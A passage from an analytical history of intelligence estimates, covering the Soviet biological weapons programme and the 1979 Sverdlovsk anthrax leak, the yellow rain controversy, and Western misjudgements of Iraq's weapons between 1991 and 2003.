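The Allied scientists were right that enough good physicists remained in Germany to make a bomb conceivable. They overestimated the programme because they judged it by its best people and knew too little about its budget, labour and factories. German planners had good reason to think the Soviet command was weak in 1941, but they wrongly assumed that the weakness was permanent, that the army was smaller than it was and less able to raise new divisions, and that the government would collapse.

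Fear also affects what leaders hear. Several heads of Soviet military intelligence had been arrested or shot before Filipp Golikov took the post. In March 1941 he passed on warnings of a German attack but told Stalin that talk of war that spring was probably British or German disinformation. Stalin's armies were unprepared in June partly because he did not believe such warnings. German generals took the disaster at the border as proof that the Red Army could not fight. But some of the disaster happened because Stalin was misinformed, and Germany could surprise him that way only once. There is less sign that the dismissals in Germany corrupted reporting. The remaining physicists gave officials a cautious account of the bomb, and the Allies did not allow for how little enthusiasm it would arouse.

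The two purges had opposite effects on outsiders' access to information. The German dismissals sent well-informed scientists abroad, but their knowledge of German physics was soon out of date, and the Allies relied on it until Rosbaud and other sources supplied newer information. The Soviet purge cut outsiders off. An officer could now lose his post for associating with a foreigner, and in 1941 the British mission in Moscow found that police surveillance made contact with the city's people almost impossible. Foreign staffs read about the arrests in 1937 but had little way of learning that thousands of the dismissed men were later back in uniform. Military History Visualized's *Operation Barbarossa* quotes German intelligence admitting, in a description of the Soviet high command, that the details were unknown. The German generals planned their campaign as though such gaps did not matter,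 and Halder reached his figure of 360 divisions only after his armies had met them in the field.

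## Soviet biological weapons: a treaty promise broken in secret

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975 and forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile disease agents and toxins as weapons. The treaty banned the Soviet biological weapons programme, whereas the Allies in 1943 and the Germans in 1941 had misjudged things that their rivals had never promised to give up. The convention allows defensive research and has no inspection system. A state that suspected another of cheating could ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

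A state that planned to cheat could sign such a treaty as easily as an honest one, and might even gain more from signing if its rivals disarmed and stopped looking for violations. The Soviet government signed while it was enlarging its biological weapons programme.

### An American renunciation that Moscow did not believe

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and over the next three years the United States destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign reporters. The Soviet Union at first opposed a British proposal for a separate treaty on biological weapons, but changed its position in 1971, as Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Sometime between 1969 and 1971 it also decided to build a much larger programme around the new techniques of genetic engineering, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet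 Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*.

The Soviet side was not persuaded that the United States had given up biological weapons, even though destroying an arsenal looks like a hard signal to fake. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were about to become cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the Soviet programme that the Americans were still working on biological weapons. The usual story was that the research had moved to universities and private companies. For anyone who believed this, the closure of a military laboratory was almost no evidence of disarmament, since the Americans would have closed it in either case.

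Zilinskas thinks that senior Soviet intelligence officers must have known the truth, but that military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities to win money for weapons. The Americans had also undermined their own credibility in the late 1960s by running a deception operation that falsely implied they had a clandestine biological programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake" in their book, which the Federation of American Scientists summarises in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

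Soviet scientists had their own reasons to encourage the fear. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind and needed money. Colleagues said he had remarked that the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". He may never have said this, but most of the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named him as the programme's most influential advocate.

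### Biopreparat

*Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) reports that the Politburo created and funded a new organisation, Biopreparat, in 1973 and 1974. Its official purpose was civilian biotechnology and pharmaceutical work. It did some of this work, but Davis puts the civilian share at little more than 15% of the activity at any of its 52 sites. A general ran Biopreparat, and it answered ultimately to the Ministry of Defence and the party leadership. Davis estimates that it employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and that the ministry's own laboratories employed another 15,000.

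These totals depend on what counts as part of the programme. Some of the 52 sites were garages, workshops or cover operations. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants, a similar total, but places some of the institutes under the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture.

Few people in the Soviet government knew about the programme. Zilinskas reports that it had a higher classification than nuclear weapons, because the treaty was about to make it illegal. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed high-level Soviet planners and analysts about strategy and weapons. Zilinskas found that neither "biology" nor "biological" appeared in the two volumes of results. So an outsider with excellent contacts in the Soviet General Staff could have heard nothing about biological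 weapons, and would have been wrong to take this as a sign that there were none.

Western governments made little effort to look for a Soviet biological weapons programme. After 1969 they closed intelligence desks and cut budgets, and their specialists retired or moved to other work. In 1979 a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous". Davis blames this neglect on the American renunciation of biological weapons, the treaty and a preoccupation with nuclear weapons. If he is right, the treaty made it less likely that anyone would notice a violation.

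### Tainted meat

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city 1,400 km east of Moscow that was closed to foreigners. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, but people can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or, very rarely, by breathing in spores. Compound 19, a military microbiology facility, stood in the southern part of the city.

The first report in the West appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), the CIA at first thought there was too little evidence to blame a weapons laboratory. Its analysts then went back to satellite pictures and intercepts from the spring, and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. They also learned that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, had visited the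 city. In a memorandum from about 1980, the CIA called the evidence for an accident with a weapons agent circumstantial but "compelling".

The Soviet government replied in March 1980 that people had eaten tainted meat, and that the Americans were inventing a pretext for an arms race. It gave a much fuller account to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, when he visited Moscow in 1986. Soviet physicians repeated that account to audiences in the United States in 1988. They said that animals south of the city had caught anthrax from contaminated feed, and that the meat had reached people through the black market. They listed 96 human cases, 79 of them gastrointestinal, and said that 64 of those 79 patients had died.

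Meselson had doubted the American explanation since the CIA first asked him to review the evidence, much of which was second-hand reporting from Soviet doctors. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. After the 1988 meetings Meselson called the meat account "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes their earlier view more cautiously, saying that those who attended the meetings thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence from autopsies and from the pattern of infection.

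Major General David Einsel, a senior American intelligence officer, thought the Soviet statistics counted against the Soviet claim that tainted meat caused the outbreak. In his April 1988 memorandum, *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel 1988), he pointed out that about two-thirds of the victims were men, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. Families share meals, so tainted meat should have made several people ill in at least some homes. The Soviet Union normally had about 17 cases of intestinal anthrax a year. The Soviet physicians answered that the man of the house got the largest portion and that drinking had damaged men's stomachs. This could explain why more men than women fell ill, but it does not easily explain why no household had more than one case.

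Einsel's points were good evidence, and scientists without access to secret intelligence could have given them more weight. But the evidence was also consistent with a workplace outbreak, such as one caused by bad meat in a factory canteen. Someone had to find out where the victims had been to tell whether they were infected through meat or through the air.

### What the map could show

Meselson kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk, and after the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian government let his team visit in June 1992 and again in August 1993. Local officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the team compiled its list of victims from other sources. The government had drawn up a list of 68 names from KGB files when it compensated the families. The team compared these names with gravestones in the part of a cemetery set aside for anthrax victims,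 and with notes that pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with survivors and with relatives and friends of the dead to find out where each victim had worked and spent time in the days before falling ill.

The team had information on 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. Separately, they could establish both a home and a workplace for 66 of the 77. They mapped where each of these people had probably been during the daytime in the week of 2 April, and 57 were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked outside the strip but lived in it, and the team counted them at their homes, bringing the total to 60. That choice favoured the airborne explanation, but 57 out of 66 is striking even without it.

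The team dated the exposure partly from the movements of five men who lived and worked in other parts of the city but had attended military reserve classes at an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening. The first recorded illness began on 4 April. If everyone breathed in spores from a single release, the release probably happened between those dates.

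An archive in Colorado held the weather observations from the city's airport. Between the first class and the first illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. In the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of the reports recorded wind from that direction. The team also found records of anthrax among livestock in six villages beyond the city, all along the same line, the farthest about 50 km away.

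Soviet officials would have blamed meat whether or not spores had escaped, so their statements were almost no evidence either way. Refugees' rumours of a military accident were not much better, since people living near a secret laboratory might well blame it for any epidemic. The map of cases was better evidence because a leak and bad meat would produce different patterns. Bad meat sold in southern Sverdlovsk could cause a cluster of cases there, but there would be no reason for those cases to fall in a thin strip along the wind direction of one particular Monday.

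Suppose, for illustration, that tainted meat had a 5% chance of producing a pattern like this one by coincidence, and an airborne release had an 80% chance. The likelihood ratio would then be 16 in favour of a release, so someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely would now be about 94% confident in a release. The pattern would also have been extremely hard to fake. The KGB could remove hospital files, but it could not change weather records in Colorado, and the gravestones and the reservist's diary that confirmed the date of the first class had seemed harmless.

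Two pieces of evidence for the meat account were weaker than they looked. First, veterinarians had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones, which seemed to point to the animals as the source. Meselson and colleagues found documents mentioning earlier losses, but the first animal death with a documented diagnosis was on 5 April, a day after the first human case. Second, people had kept falling ill for six weeks, although doctors had thought that inhaled anthrax appeared within days. American analysts had supposed that contaminated meat caused a second wave of cases. But experiments on monkeys had shown that the disease could take many weeks to appear, so a single release could account for all the cases. The team could not explain why none of the victims was younger than 24.

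The American account was right about the cause but wrong about much else. The table compares it with the Soviet account and the later study.

| | Soviet physicians, 1988 | US Defense Intelligence Agency, 1986 | Meselson and colleagues, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route of infection | Meat and contact with animals | Air, and later perhaps food | Air |
| Event at Compound 19 | None | Probably an explosion | A release of unknown cause |
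| Cases | 96 | Possibly 1,000 or more | 77 documented |
| Deaths | 64 | Hundreds | 66 documented |

The Soviet death toll was thus close to the documented one, while the American figure was several times too high. The true number may be somewhat larger, because of the missing hospital records. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses who put it at about 105. Anyone who judged the two accounts by their casualty figures would have found the Soviet one more reliable, although its main claim was false.

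The map showed where the spores came from, but not whether the laboratory was using them for weapons or for vaccine work, which the treaty allowed. American specialists thought far more spores had escaped than Meselson's team estimated, and regarded the larger amount as a sign of weapons work. Better evidence of what the laboratory was doing came from people who had worked in the programme.

### What the defectors added

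Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) dates the defection to late October, while Zilinskas gives March. Pasechnik told the British how large the Biopreparat network was and that its civilian work was a cover.

Hoffman's account draws on Kremlin papers that show how officials prepared their denials. In December 1989 they decided to keep saying that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had natural causes. The following January, the foreign ministry suggested telling the West that an investigation was under way and exchanging some information. Defence minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict earlier Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons, and the ministry backed down.

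On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors formally protested. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw military industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev what Hoffman describes as a very selective history of the programme. Officials were misleading their own president as well as foreigners, so even a sincere assurance from Gorbachev could have been false. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had less excuse, because he had taken part in the discussions about concealment. When US Secretary of State James Baker raised the matter during a car journey that May, Shevardnadze answered that he "didn't think it could be so". In August he used prepared talking points that included the line "We have no biological weapons."

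After long negotiations, a British and American team visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but came away more suspicious than before.

In 1992 a more senior man, Kanatjan Alibekov (later known as Ken Alibek), defected to the United States. A former deputy director of Biopreparat, he confirmed that the programme was offensive and told PBS Frontline that workers at Compound 19 had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. The American theory of an explosion was therefore probably wrong.

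The defectors showed that the West had badly underestimated the programme. Pasechnik is commonly said to have described something ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. Wampler and Blanton observe that even the Reagan administration's accusations in the 1980s, which many scientists thought exaggerated, understated its scale. American intelligence had overestimated the deaths from one accident but missed most of the organisation behind it.

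Defectors have reasons to make their knowledge sound important, but these two left separately, their accounts broadly agreed, and the visits and the Kremlin papers supported them. Their knowledge was limited because Biopreparat's staff, including its managers, were not cleared to know about the highest decisions and had learned much of what they knew about military plans from colleagues in uniform. The Ministry of Defence laboratories remained largely unknown.

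### What Yeltsin admitted

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In February 1992 he told President George Bush privately that the American accusations about the treaty and the accident were correct. That spring he told a Russian newspaper, "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush", and said his experts had tried to keep the truth from him. He also said the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak.

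An admission like this is much stronger evidence than a denial, because an innocent state has almost no reason to confess to breaking a treaty. Confessing was easier for Yeltsin because he could blame a government that no longer existed, but that does not explain why he would invent a violation he would then have to clean up. He ordered the programme to stop, but Britain and the United States concluded from Alibek's information that it was continuing, and challenged Russia about it as late as 1993.

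Other Russian officials never accepted his account. Valentin Yevstigneyev, a general in charge of biological defence, said in 1998 that nobody on the Sverdlovsk base, Compound 19, had fallen ill, although the government's own compensation list had included five of its residents. After Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials returned to saying that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that Russia's military biological institutes were still closed to outsiders, who therefore could not establish how much of the programme had survived.

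### Yellow rain

American officials were right to accuse the Soviet Union over Sverdlovsk, but during the same period they made a second accusation that was probably false. Secretary of State Alexander Haig said in a speech in Berlin on 13 September 1981 that the Soviet Union was supplying its allies in South-East Asia with mycotoxins, which are poisons made by fungi (Tucker, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, 2001). Refugees from Laos had described aircraft dropping a yellow substance on their villages, after which people fell ill and died. A laboratory reported finding mycotoxins in samples. In February 1982 a Special National Intelligence Estimate concluded that Soviet-made toxins were the best explanation of all the evidence, and that thousands had died in South-East Asia.

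The Soviet government denied the charge, as it had denied the one about Sverdlovsk. Neither denial could be trusted, although this one was probably true. Iraq's denial before the 2003 war met with similar disbelief.

Scientists who examined the yellow spots on leaves and stones under a microscope found mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the pollen was part of the weapon. But the grains were largely hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them, and they came from plants that local bees visit. Meselson and Thomas Seeley, a bee specialist, went to Thailand in 1984 and saw swarms of wild honeybees produce a shower of yellow droppings as they flew overhead. Chinese scientists had described similar showers in the 1970s. Like the Sverdlovsk map, the hollow grains could be used to distinguish between the competing explanations, because a weapons factory had no reason to use pollen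 that bees had already digested.

The chemical evidence also weakened. Other laboratories, including British and American government ones, tested many samples and failed to confirm the toxins. American investigators who re-interviewed refugees found that some accounts were second-hand or had changed. The administration still repeated the charge in its 1987 report on Soviet compliance, as Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson noted in *Yellow Rain* (1987).

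The Reagan administration presented the yellow rain and Sverdlovsk accusations together as evidence that Moscow was breaking the treaty. The failure of the yellow rain evidence probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk, because the same agencies were making both claims. It was reasonable to trust those agencies less after such a serious mistake. But the mistake concerned refugees' testimony and laboratory samples from Laos, and was little help in judging whether roadblocks and decontamination trucks had stood outside a laboratory in Sverdlovsk.

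The bees explain the yellow spots well, but not the illnesses and deaths. Some analysts still think that aircraft spread something harmful in Laos, perhaps riot-control gas or another chemical that nobody managed to sample. Others attribute the deaths to ordinary disease and the hardships of war. Investigators had little access to the villages at the time, so the dispute is unlikely to be settled.

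## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: a true denial that was not believed

In December 2002 Iraq declared that it had no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and this was essentially true. Few governments believed it. American and British leaders told their publics that Iraq was hiding such weapons, and in March 2003 their forces invaded Iraq. Afterwards the occupying powers could search the whole country, read its files and question the people who had run its weapons programmes. Historians can therefore check the estimates of Iraq's weapons programmes more thoroughly than those of the Soviet biological programme.

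### Twelve years of suspicion

After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept sanctions in place until inspectors confirmed that it had. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected nuclear sites, and a new body, UNSCOM, inspected the rest.

In November 1990 American analysts judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated programme. The inspections soon showed that Iraq had been trying several methods of enriching uranium and was much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. This history comes from the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction (WMD) by a panel that President George W. Bush had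 appointed.

Iraq also tried to hide the programme after the war. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of military industry, ordered his staff to collect incriminating papers and equipment and move them to where inspectors would not find them. The IAEA found evidence of enrichment anyway, and in 1991 Iraq admitted to a large programme but not to all of its work on centrifuges. It disclosed most of the rest only after Kamel defected in 1995 and inspectors obtained many documents.

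Kamel's defection destroyed Iraq's remaining credibility, although part of his testimony supported its denials. He told his interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material and that the programmes were moribund. The public heard that he had said the programmes were continuing. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, cannot explain who spread the false version or why the agencies paid so little attention to the true one. Kamel had run the concealment himself, so analysts had reason to be careful with him. But a defector who wants to be useful gains more by describing an active programme than a defunct one, so his account was better evidence than an ordinary Iraqi denial.

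American analysts estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb once it restarted its nuclear programme. By October 1997 they could not say whether it had restarted. The analysts lost their best source in 1998, when the inspectors left after Saddam had stopped them from working. In December 2000 the analysts still saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to restart the programme. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) judged that the estimates before 2002 were roughly right about nuclear weapons and missiles but too high for chemical and biological weapons. It suggested that analysts had failed to allow for the decay of old stocks and had assumed that production would keep growing despite the inspections.

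### The October 2002 estimate

The US intelligence agencies set out their joint view in a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, which they wrote in a hurry and only because Congress insisted. After the invasion, an American-led team, the Iraq Survey Group, searched for what the estimate described. The table gives both sets of findings as the WMD Commission reports them.

| | October 2002 estimate | Iraq Survey Group |
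|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and would probably have a weapon this decade, though not before 2007 to 2009 | No attempt to rebuild the programme after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile production plants | No stockpiles and no mobile plants |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably had stocks of up to 500 tonnes | No substantial stockpiles and no credible sign of new production |
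| Missiles | Some had ranges above the UN limit | Correct |

In November 2002 the Security Council demanded a full account of Iraq's weapons, and on 7 December Iraq delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages. Iraq denied in it that it had any banned weapons. This denial was weak evidence by itself, so outsiders relied mostly on a purchase, an informant and some missing records.

### The aluminium tubes

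In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a strong aluminium alloy, and later obtained samples after officials abroad seized a shipment. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were most likely rotors, the thin, strong tubes in which a gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at great speed to enrich it. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought the tubes could be adapted for a centrifuge but were poorly suited to one, and that Iraq more probably wanted them as bodies for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The IAEA and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Department of Energy.

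The best evidence that the tubes were for rockets was several years old. In 1996 Iraq had declared to inspectors a conventional rocket whose tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as the new ones. That match was much more likely if Iraq wanted the new tubes for rockets than if it wanted them for centrifuges.

In arguing that the tubes were not meant for rockets, the CIA relied on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which called them a poor choice for rocket bodies. But the Center's analysts had missed the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA also pointed out that Iraq had bought the tubes through intermediaries. This proved very little, because UN resolutions also forbade Iraq to import such tubes for conventional weapons, and Iraq often used front companies even to buy legitimate goods.

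The third argument was better, because Iraq had specified the tubes to much finer tolerances than a simple rocket seemed to need. After the war, Iraqi sources explained that the engineers had tightened the specifications to try to make the rockets more accurate. Their chief wanted quick results, so they had no time to find the cause of the inaccuracy, and the lead engineer feared being blamed for rejected parts. The Survey Group accepted this explanation, though it noted that Iraq had also been making the same rockets from inferior local tubes.

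Every agency agreed that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges, and the CIA stressed this to policymakers. But the agencies disagreed about whether Iraq had bought them for that purpose, and Jervis finds that officials often failed to separate the two questions. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, apparently did not learn of the disagreement until the agencies were drafting the estimate.

The Department of Energy's dissent also had less effect because the department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It based this view partly on reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The reports about Niger rested on forged documents, and the other agencies gave them little weight. Jervis suspects that the department's analysts believed the African reports because a technical failure kept them from receiving a CIA cable that discredited those reports. Only INR rejected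 the overall nuclear judgement, and even INR allowed that there might be a limited effort.

### Curveball

One Iraqi informant of German intelligence, code-named Curveball, was the source of almost all the American information about mobile biological laboratories, and he had made it up.

American analysts never read Curveball's own words. The Germans questioned him and wrote summaries, which the US Defense Intelligence Agency summarised again for the analysts. The Germans let only one American meet him, once, and that person came away sceptical. The CIA's operations branch had the most experience of spotting fabricators, but it began checking Curveball only in late 2002 because he was not its source.

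Some operations officers thought the analysts could test Curveball by checking his story against the other evidence. It fitted, partly because the analysts already believed that countries were moving biological weapons work out of large fixed plants. They trusted him because his story matched this belief, and the story then made them more confident in it. Jervis adds that the story may have fitted so well because Curveball had researched it on the internet. When overhead photographs contradicted one of his crucial claims, analysts put the discrepancy down to Iraqi deception.

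In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's account in a speech to the Security Council. By then people inside the intelligence agencies were sharing serious doubts about it, but nobody told Powell. When one officer questioned the material, his boss told him that the war would happen "regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say".

Curveball's reports also led analysts to raise their estimates of Iraq's chemical weapons, because they reasoned that a government making one banned weapon was probably making others. Several uncertain reports can support one another if they come from separate sources and each has some chance of being true. But different reports could describe the same source differently, so analysts thought they had more sources than they did.

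### Missing material and well-hidden weapons

Iraq had admitted to making chemical and biological agents before 1991 but could not prove that it had destroyed them all. Many analysts took the gaps in its accounts as a sign that it had kept some. But destroying weapons in secret would also leave gaps, and this is largely what Iraq had done.

According to the unredacted passages of "Misreading Intentions", a CIA retrospective of January 2006 obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), Iraqi leaders found the first inspections more intrusive than they had expected. They panicked and secretly destroyed much of what they had not declared, along with the evidence, and so lost most of their means of proving that those weapons were gone. According to postwar investigators, scientists also would not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and feared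 what he would do if he found out.

When inspectors caught Iraq hiding things between 1991 and 1995, it usually had something real to hide. Analysts had good reason to suspect deception in 2002, but Jervis argues that they treated it as a fact when they should have tested it. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a probable "cover story". One CIA memo cited years of fruitless searching for biological production units as a sign that the units "are well hidden". Powell quoted intercepted orders telling military bases to remove all traces of banned weapons. He took the orders as proof of concealment, but officials trying to comply could equally have issued them.

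If analysts expect to find nothing whether or not the weapons exist, then finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change their minds. They can instead look for other things a real programme would need. A centrifuge plant needs many components besides rotors, and there was little sign that Iraq was buying the others. Mobile laboratories handling dangerous agents should have had safety equipment with them, and nobody had seen any. The agencies had also contacted Iraqi scientists around the world and learned almost nothing about current programmes. Each absence was still compatible with active programmes, which might, for example, have used a network of scientists unknown to the West, but the estimate did not discuss such explanations.

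Analysts also read too much into what they did see. They took certain tanker trucks at suspect sites as a sign of chemical weapons, because such trucks had accompanied chemical weapons during the Gulf War. But Iraq might also station the trucks beside ordinary munitions, because those are dangerous too.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in the autumn of 2002, which gave the American and British intelligence agencies a chance to check their conclusions. Although the inspectors had time to follow up only about half the leads that Britain gave them, they found nothing at a supposedly key biological weapons site and saw Iraq using the aluminium tubes in rockets. Yet neither country's agencies revised their estimates. Lord Butler's official inquiry into British intelligence called this lack of interest "odd". Jervis suspects that analysts had realised that war was coming and that a reassessment would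 be unwelcome.

### Why Saddam Hussein left room for doubt

Iraq officially denied having banned weapons, but its treatment of the inspectors made its position ambiguous. Saddam wanted the Security Council to lift sanctions, so he needed it to believe that he had disarmed. But he also wanted his enemies at home and Iran, which he had fought for eight years in the 1980s, to think that he might still have the weapons. American investigators concluded after the war that his government never resolved this contradiction. Jervis finds the policy hard to understand even in retrospect, because Iran was hardly eager for another war and the bluff could not stop an American attack.

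Bluffing explains only part of the obstruction. Saddam feared that unlimited inspections would help the United States find and assassinate him. His officials regarded private meetings between scientists and foreigners as a security threat, and they held back documents about chemical attacks on Iran because they thought someone might use them in lawsuits. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA's "Misreading Intentions" faulted the agency's analysts for not looking at events "through an Iraqi prism", from the position of a paranoid dictatorship. The analysts correctly saw that Iraq was hiding things, but assumed these were weapons.

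Saddam too misjudged his opponents, misreading both the inspectors' abilities and the likely American response, according to Pincus's (2012) Washington Post article on the same CIA paper. By late 2002 he had persuaded himself that the United States would not attack because it already had the military presence it wanted in the region. *The CIA misread Saddam*, an October 2004 report in The Vindicator, adds that he greatly overestimated American spies. If he believed that the CIA already knew he had no weapons, he would have seen little point in trying harder to prove it.

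Saddam's subordinates kept things from him, as the story of the anthrax shows. David Kay, the first head of the Iraq Survey Group, suggested in January 2004 that scientists had also obtained money from him for fanciful weapons projects. But there is little reason to think that they deceived him about whether Iraq still had the weapons, because he had made the important decisions himself. According to the WMD Commission, only a handful of his closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy chemical and biological stocks. Other senior Iraqis could therefore sincerely believe that the weapons still existed. If the CIA had recruited one of them, he might have passed a lie detector test and still been wrong.

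Much of what outsiders know about Saddam's motives comes from interviews with him and his officials in captivity. These self-reports are weaker evidence than the failure to find any weapons, because the captives had an interest in making their decisions look sensible.

### How much better the analysts could have done

The WMD Commission thought it reasonable for analysts to start from the hypothesis that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, given that Saddam had used chemical weapons, concealed his programmes and failed to account for old stocks. In its view, the hypothesis gradually became a presumption, until analysts were demanding proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. It concluded that analysts could have come much closer to the truth and should have told policymakers how thin the evidence was.

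Jervis accepts most of these criticisms but doubts that correcting the errors would have led analysts to the right answer. He thinks the most reasonable judgement in 2002 was that Iraq probably had active programmes and a small stock of chemical and perhaps biological weapons. He says the evidence could have won a civil case against Saddam but not a criminal one. Every intelligence service, including those of countries that opposed the war, apparently believed that Iraq had active programmes. Nobody inside or outside the agencies proposed an explanation close to the true one. Jervis notes in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006) that Israeli intelligence assigned a team to argue against the prevailing view, but the team persuaded no one.

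Jervis's case is strongest for chemical and biological weapons in October 2002. It is weaker for nuclear weapons, because the Department of Energy and INR had already explained what was wrong with the evidence about the tubes. Jervis traces the CIA's position largely to one analyst, and thinks the agency would probably have ended up close to INR's view with someone else in that job. His case is also weaker for March 2003, because by then inspectors had spent months looking and had found nothing. That should have reduced everyone's confidence, even allowing for the sites they had not reached.

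The excessive certainty had several causes. The President's daily briefings were short and had bold headlines, and a series of items from one source could look like independent confirmation. Senior officials also saw reports from a highly placed Iraqi, apparently the foreign minister, Naji Sabri, that were too secret to show the working analysts. Accounts differ on what he said, but Tenet later confirmed that the reports had affected his thinking. The nuclear judgement was labelled only "moderate confidence", but even that was too high.

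Overconfidence also occurs beyond this case. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, examined more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO members and partner countries, and found that the officials were generally overconfident. The Canadian analysts described earlier were underconfident, but they were specialists in the regions they covered.

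Many critics blame political pressure. Senator John Rockefeller complained in 2004 that the Senate Intelligence Committee's report gave an incomplete picture, and wrote of "the shaping of intelligence analysis" before the war. The WMD Commission found no evidence that pressure had changed the estimates, and Jervis largely agrees. He points out that the agencies resisted heavy pressure to find a close link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and that the CIA's alarming analysis of the tubes dates from spring 2001, when there was little pressure. But he thinks the political atmosphere encouraged certainty and discouraged a second look, especially in the last months before the invasion.

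Less certain intelligence might have changed some votes in Congress and the British Parliament, but Jervis doubts it would have changed Bush's decision. Jervis has advised the CIA and led a small team that studied the Iraq failure, so he may judge analysts generously. Even so, his comparisons with other countries' services and with the al-Qaeda question are strong evidence that political pressure was not the main cause.

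### American estimates of other nuclear programmes

*Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper by the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount on American misjudgements of foreign nuclear programmes, describes how the United States overestimated the progress of some countries and underestimated that of others. In *Weapons grade*, Koch reports a later count by Montgomery, covering 16 countries that analysts thought had pursued nuclear weapons, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. Montgomery judged that the United States had overestimated the nuclear capabilities of nine of them, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

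Nine out of 16 is a narrow majority, and how far the record leans towards exaggeration also depends on how many of the other seven estimates were too low rather than about right. Giving each country a single code also hides changes over time. American analysts underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme in 1990 and overestimated it in 2002, so Iraq's code depends on which estimate the researcher scores.

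North Korea shows how quickly a code can go out of date. In 2010 Montgomery doubted American claims that the country had a developed centrifuge programme for enriching uranium. That November the North Koreans showed Siegfried Hecker, a visiting American physicist, a modern centrifuge plant. The Americans later seem to have underestimated North Korea's progress on missiles. Good Authority cites a New York Times report that officials had told President Trump he would have at least four years to slow or stop North Korea's work on a nuclear missile that could reach an American city. North Korea first flight-tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, less than six months after he took office.

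Montgomery argues that existing policy influenced analysts and that this explains many of their errors. For example, American warnings about North Korea became more alarming as relations worsened in the early 2000s. This fits his explanation, but alarming intelligence also leads governments to adopt harsher policies, so the timing alone cannot show which caused the other.

In Iraq's case, the memory of having underestimated Saddam in 1991 was probably at least as important. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the joint estimates, later observed that analysts in 2002 feared another such surprise. They were so anxious not to repeat the mistake that they took weak evidence of a nuclear programme too seriously.

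## China's military purges since 2023 and what they do to outside estimates

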